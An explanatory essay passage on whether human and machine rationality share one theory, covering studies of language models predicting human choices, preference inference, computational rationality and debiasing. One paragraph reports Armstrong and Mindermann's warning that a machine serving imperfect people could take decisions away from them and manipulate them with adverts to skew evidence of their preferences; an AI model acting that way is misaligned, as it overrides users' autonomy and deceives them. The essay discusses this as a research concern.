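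Choosing the option with the highest average payout is a narrow standard of rationality. Someone who prefers a certain $100 to a 5% chance of $10,000 can still satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. So the study shows that the models misjudge how people choose, but people who took the option that paid less on average weren't necessarily wrong.

In a second experiment, the models were given an imaginary person's choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly they suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing one sweet over two others suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over nothing. GPT-4o ranked 47 choices almost exactly as people had, with a correlation of 0.97, and both rankings were close to that of a formula that assumes people choose rationally. Psychologists had already found that people expect others to be more rational than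 they really are. Liu and colleagues suggest that this expectation is why language models seem to behave like people even when the models don't. But the experiment tested only whether the models agreed with people, since nobody knew how much the imaginary person liked each sweet.

A later study, *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), found that models also overestimate their opponents in a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If all the players reasoned perfectly and expected the same of each other, they would all pick 0. Real players usually pick higher numbers. If the average is 36, for example, the winning number is 24, and a player who picked 2 guessed too low by expecting too much reasoning from the others. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People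 Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost in this way. They included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

People seem to expect more of machines as well. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies, describes an experiment in which people picked lower numbers when playing against language models than when playing against other people.

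Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more like people's on questions about preferences, but often more rational on questions about beliefs. But the study tested the models' own decisions, and a model that chooses rationally could still predict that people won't.

Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, found that GPT-5 showed no trace of a common human bias, letting what we know affect our guesses about what others believe. For example, a traveller who has read that her flight is late may assume that her sister has heard too. Software that doesn't account for this mistake may not suggest that she message her sister.

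### Deciding which choices are mistakes

Better predictions solve only part of the problem. Suppose the software can predict that 30% of travellers will switch to the nonstop flight when a website lists the bag fee separately. It still has to choose between booking the flight they would pick from that display and the one they would pick if shown total prices. A machine therefore needs a model of how people choose and a normative standard for which choices are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

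Software that assumes a person makes too few mistakes will repeat the ones she makes. If it assumes too many, it may replace her wishes with its own theory of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine trying to satisfy an imperfect person's goals would have a reason to take decisions away from her. It might also influence the evidence about her preferences, for example by showing her manipulative adverts and then concluding from her purchases that she likes the products.

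One reply is that people handle this problem every day. A friend who sees the traveller pay $340 will assume that she misread the bag fee, not that she wants bad flights, and almost everyone would agree with him. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Engineers might then only need to give machines the same assumptions, and GPT-4o's answers about the sweets suggest that language models have already learned some of them.

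This reply seems right about simple slips. The theorem shows that a machine needs some assumption about how people choose, but it doesn't show that a good assumption is hard to find. Google Maps found better routes without a complete theory of drivers' mistakes.

The reply is much weaker where people disagree, because there is then no shared assumption for a machine to adopt. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in Allais's gambles were rational, and their answers differed. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Another study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The people who judged the doughnut trips split almost evenly.

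People can also share the software's wrong assumptions. Suppose the traveller has firm plans but pays $50 on every trip for the right to cancel, because she hates losing money. Software that assumes she cares only about average costs will conclude that she thinks she may well cancel, and might start offering her flexible dates. A friend who assumes the same thing wouldn't notice the mistake.

The software can often just ask her. Suppose it is 90% sure that she chose the $340 nonstop because she misread the bag fee, and thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer refunds fares but not bag fees. Suppose also that the nonstop is worth $10 more to her than the one-stop. If she made a mistake, booking the nonstop again will cost her $20. If her employer refunds the fare, switching her to the one-stop will cost her $50, made up of the $40 bag fee and the $10 by which she prefers the nonstop.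 The expected losses are

book the nonstop again: 0.9 × $20 = $18

switch to the one-stop: 0.1 × $50 = $5

A question that takes her ten seconds to answer costs her about 8 cents if she values her time at $30 an hour.

Asking people about bag fees works well because they can easily check the answer. Asking about deeper matters works less well, since even the order of the questions can change what people report about their values. A smoker may say in the morning that she wants to quit and in the evening that she enjoys smoking too much to stop. A machine built to help her would still have to decide which answer to act on.

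## Whether improving human and machine rationality is one project or two

A travel company might find that its customers and its booking software both make worse choices when a website lists the bag fee separately. It could teach the customers to add up the fees and retrain the software. Whether these are one project or two depends on what they share. Doctors and vets rely on much of the same biology but often use different treatments and usually train at different schools. People who study human and machine rationality might likewise share a theory of good choice but not their methods. They could also work closely together even if no single theory covers both people and machines.

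### A theory for minds and machines

In *Computational rationality*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) argue that the study of minds, brains and machines is converging on one theory. The ideal in this theory, as in resource rationality, is to maximise expected utility, taking into account the time and effort that computing requires. Evolution, engineers or the agent itself can adapt the agent's methods to its needs.

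Gershman and colleagues are especially interested in agents that decide, as they think, whether to keep thinking. They describe a medical program that advised on a patient with breathing trouble. The longer it computed, the more precisely it could estimate the patient's condition, but delay could make treatment less useful. The program therefore kept estimating the value of further computation. When that value fell to zero, it stopped and recommended the best action it had found.

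A traveller can end a search in the same way. Suppose, as before, that after n checks she can expect to pay 10/n dollars more than the lowest fare, and that each check costs her 40 cents. Her fifth check should save her 10/4 − 10/5 = $0.50, so it is worth making. A sixth would save only 10/5 − 10/6 ≈ $0.33, so she stops at five. The square-root formula also gives five as the best number, but she didn't have to work it out in advance.

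Experiments suggest that people do something like this. When people choose between tasks that differ in difficulty and reward, their choices fit a utility function in which mental effort lowers a task's value. In another study, people consistently chose list-sorting methods that balanced time and accuracy sensibly.

The theory can also explain some apparent mistakes, such as people's tendency to overestimate how often lethal accidents happen. Someone who has time to imagine only a few possibilities may do well to start with the ones that matter most, even if this distorts her idea of how common they are. This explanation is plausible, but like others that appeal to mental limits, it needs separate evidence that the limit exists.

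McCorduck, in *Identifying The Principles, Perhaps The Laws, Of Intelligence*, read the paper by Gershman and colleagues as announcing a search for laws of intelligence, like Newton's laws of motion. They are more modest, and admit that a genuine unifying theory is still "mostly a promise for the future".

### What has moved between the fields

Whether ideas from one field have worked in another is a better test than anyone's hopes for the theory. Expected utility was slow to catch on in AI. Until the late 1980s, many AI researchers relied on logic and rules of thumb because they thought probabilities and utilities were too inflexible and needed too much computation.

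AI researchers returned to probability partly because they wanted programs that could handle uncertainty in fields such as medicine. To make the calculations manageable, they developed Bayesian networks, which store only the direct connections between facts. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient would have more than a million entries. If each fact depends directly on at most two others, a network needs at most 80 entries. Gershman and colleagues partly credit such methods for IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show Jeopardy!, and for Google's self-driving car.

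These successes influenced psychology. In the 1950s, psychologists described people as intuitive statisticians, but some abandoned this view in the 1970s and 1980s as experiments revealed systematic errors. Progress in AI helped to revive the view, partly by supplying ways to approximate the right calculations with less computation. One such method, the particle filter, keeps a limited number of guesses and favours those that fit each new piece of evidence. Google's car used particle filters to keep track of its surroundings. The same method may describe how people follow several moving dots at once, and it predicts that fast dots are harder to follow.

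It may also explain why readers stumble over the sentence "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped". The sentence means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped, but most readers first assume that she brought it. A program that keeps only 20 guesses about the grammar may drop the right one before it reaches "tripped", and then it can't make sense of the sentence. This explanation is more useful to a psychologist than saying that people have limited memories, because it predicts which sentences will cause trouble.

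Some resemblances between the fields didn't come from borrowing. Rats and people seem to rely partly on planning and partly on stored habits, and AI researchers have found that a similar combination works well in software. By 2014, they had shown that a Go program with both a trained network and a search through future moves beat programs with only one of the two. Similar problems may have led to similar solutions. That would support a shared theory, but it wouldn't show that either field needed the other.

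It is less clear how much AI has gained from psychology. Gershman and colleagues write that Herbert Simon's work on rules of thumb came to dominate a large part of AI, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that his idea of bounded rationality has largely remained separate from the field. Both may be right, since early programs could have used his rules of thumb without later researchers taking up his theory.

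Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also discuss tallying, a rule that counts the points in an option's favour and ignores how important each one is. It works well in many settings, including on new problems. If software compared flights by counting how many of three things each did better on (price, stops and arrival time), its choices would be easy to explain to a customer. But it would also choose a flight that cost $500 more because it had one fewer stop and landed ten minutes earlier.

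Researchers have had more trouble applying psychologists' tests to AI models. A model may do badly because it lacks an ability or because the test doesn't suit it, so Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi want tests that allow for the limits of both humans and machines. They also describe a "GenAI Evaluation Paradox", in which developers train language models to predict text but people judge the answers as they would judge a person's. A model continuing a story about a careless traveller may be right to predict that she will get a sum wrong, but the same mistake is a failure when the model is calculating a customer's fare.

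AI researchers disagree about what they want to build. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi set out four possible aims that Stuart Russell distinguished. Two are Simon's bounded rationality and Russell's bounded optimality. The other two are more demanding or less practical. Perfectly rational software would always make the best flight booking, while software with calculative rationality would eventually work out the best booking, but perhaps after the plane had left. Philosophers also ask whether an agent's beliefs are justified, while psychologists still dispute whether common biases are irrational. Fields can make progress without an agreed definition, but it is hard to show that they have converged on a theory of rationality when their researchers mean different things by the word.

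### Whether there is a simple theory to find

Richard Ngo has taken both sides of this question. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 to describe a view he doubted, that intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a simple equation. Fitness is essential to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for how fit a particular animal is, because that depends on its whole body and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was similarly messy in both people and neural networks.

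Ngo's doubt affects what it means to improve someone's reasoning. He told a friend that it was fine for his moral intuitions to contain some contradictions. The friend compared this to feeling that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and accepting that as an axiom. Ngo thought moral intuitions were more like tastes in food. The friend expected that a far more intelligent version of Ngo would have to resolve the contradictions or its thinking would break down. Ngo thought that version of him could keep them, and that there might be no single right way to make him more intelligent. If he is right, people and machines could both improve a great deal without coming closer to a common ideal.

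A researcher who defended the mathematical approach replied that rationality probably is more like fitness, but that biologists still learned a lot from the theory of evolution. This seems right, since a theory can explain much without giving an exact formula for each case. Ngo then said he mainly doubted that perfect rationality makes sense, because "perfect fitness" hardly does, even though one animal can be fitter than another. He preferred to start from how existing minds work. Gershman and colleagues start from the ideal and then adjust it for the time and resources that computing takes, which answers his doubt only if the ideal makes sense.

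The dispute is hard to settle because there has been little to test. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) defends a mostly mathematical search for what all agents have in common, whatever they are made of. A critic in the comments objected that such a theory should apply to humans and current AI models, which researchers can easily test. Altair agreed that he wanted testable predictions, but said that after more than three years he didn't yet have a theory to test.

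Altair compares this work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which came before modern computers. The critic replied that computation may be unusually easy to capture in a neat theory. Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, reported a small success involving Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Nobody can carry it out exactly, but Wyeth had predicted that language models would approximate it reasonably well without extra training, and he says they apparently do. He calls the evidence very loose, and it concerns prediction rather than the pursuit of goals.

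In the same discussion, Ngo wrote that he had changed his mind "dramatically" and now holds a view very close to the one he used to criticise. He thinks researchers should treat subjects such as sociology and ethics much more like physics. He has also been working towards a theory of agents that would hold at every scale, in which an agent is made up of smaller, cooperating agents. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for similar mathematics, in which a group of agents is itself an agent. A theory in which the agents vote and produce a contract would not be enough, because a contract is not an agent.

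Such a theory could connect several problems that now look separate. A smoker who in the morning wants to quit and in the evening wants to smoke, a board with circular votes, and a language model that switches between rankings might all be agents whose parts disagree. If the same mathematics described them, a good way to settle board disputes might also help the smoker or the model.

One critic of this approach thinks that a simple version would leave out most of what people care about. It might predict that a company will plan about ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt it sooner, but it wouldn't explain how millions of people can work together to build a country that starts a space programme. Ngo's change of mind isn't much evidence by itself. A successful prediction about smokers, boards and models that nobody could have made from separate theories of each would be far more convincing.

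### Teaching people and retraining models

Even if the same theory of rationality applies to people and machines, they may need different methods to improve. A teacher has to explain an idea, persuade her students that it matters and hope that they remember it, while engineers can adjust a model's internal numbers directly.

There is fairly good evidence that teaching can reduce some human biases. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a single training session, in which people played a computer game or watched a video. The game reduced bias by more than 30% at first and by more than 20% at least two months later. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave similar training to 290 graduate students, some before they worked on a business case and others afterwards. The case was modelled on the fatal decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the students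 didn't know that it measured bias. Students trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, the one that confirmed the initial hypothesis. This suggests that people can use the training when nobody reminds them of it, though the study tested only one bias with one case.

Engineers have had some success with models too. In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues asked language models to recommend flights to simulated customers. In each of five rounds, a model was shown three flights, recommended one and was then told which the customer preferred. The models used this evidence much less effectively than a program that updated its probabilities correctly. Training models to copy that program's guesses worked better than training them on the customers' true preferences, even though the program often guessed wrong in the early rounds. This is probably because its guesses were examples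 of what to conclude from a little evidence. The trained models also got better at recommending hotels and at choosing products in a simulated online shop.

In both cases, practice on one kind of problem helped with another, so the methods are more alike than one might expect. But the results don't show whether people or models learn better, because the students had one short session and then faced a very different problem, while the models trained on many examples and then faced very similar ones. A fair comparison would give both the same lessons and the same new problems.

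The costs are also very different. If a thousand customers who value their time at $30 an hour each spend an hour learning to compare fares, the lesson costs them $30,000, and the next thousand have to start from the beginning. The company can retrain its software once and copy the result. If the new version is worse, the company can restore the old one, which a teacher can't do with a student who has learned something false. But a student can argue with a lesson she thinks is wrong, while software may not object if training it to make consistent purchases removes preferential gaps that somebody wanted it to keep.

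Some remedies require no training. A law requiring websites to show total prices would help both the traveller and the software. For simple mistakes like the one over the bag fee, fixing the website may be easier than improving the reasoning of either. Tools can also help, as a calculator does for a person with a difficult sum, and Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its probabilities better once it could run code.

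### People who work on both

The LessWrong community has tried to improve human reasoning and make AI safe at the same time. According to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly wrote an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias, which began in 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog for "refining the art of human rationality". He was already working on AI, and had helped found the organisation now called MIRI in 2000. MIRI later published his early posts as a book, Rationality: From AI to Zombies. In 2021, the team that ran LessWrong expanded its work to include other projects on the future of humanity.

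The Center for Applied Rationality, which began teaching reasoning at workshops in 2012, announced in 2016 that it would focus on AI safety, hoping that people who think more clearly would do better work on the problem. This reason for combining the two aims doesn't depend on a common theory of human and machine rationality. A hospital might similarly teach its surgeons to sleep better because tired surgeons make mistakes, even though sleep and surgery follow different principles.

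A critic of linking the two projects argued in a forum discussion that teaching people to reason is more like making AI more capable than like making it safe. Better reasoning helps people get what they want, whatever that is. A dishonest travel agent who takes a reasoning course may just become better at overcharging his clients.

A supporter of the workshops disagreed, because much of this teaching aims to stop people fooling themselves. Suppose a travel agent recommends an expensive hotel because it pays her more commission, but tells herself that her client will like it better. If she learns to notice this, she may give more honest advice. The teaching looks like AI safety work in that it tries to get the parts of a mind, or the members of a group, to pursue the truth together. The supporter thought the teaching probably also helped people behave ethically, but admitted that this was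 not obvious and that she had offered no persuasive argument. The critic's point still holds for people who know they are cheating.

A community that combines the two aims can also become attached to a theory because of who joins. When Ngo was still a sceptic, he pointed out that a movement founded on the idea that people can and should be more rational would tend to attract people who already believed in a simple theory of rationality. Agreement within such a group is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than agreement among people who came to it from different fields.

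Universities are trying to bring researchers from different disciplines together. MIT's *The philosophical puzzle of rational artificial intelligence* describes the course AI and Rationality, which the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling and the philosopher Brian Hedden first taught in the autumn of 2025. An interdisciplinary group at the University of Michigan produced Chai and Railton's working paper, which argues that action is one of the main ways people learn and that the ability to act could make AI systems more intelligent too.

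Hedden says he wants to equip their students to think critically, while Kaelbling wants people who work on machine learning or robotics to examine their assumptions. Neither tries to give students a finished theory. One student, Junior Okoroafor, found it useful to put each field's idea of rationality into a formal framework because this showed which assumptions the fields shared. Another, Amanda Paredes Rioboo, said she had learned to treat mathematics and logic as a golden standard. After seeing how often people depart from it, she wondered whether the people, the machines or the standard itself were irrational.
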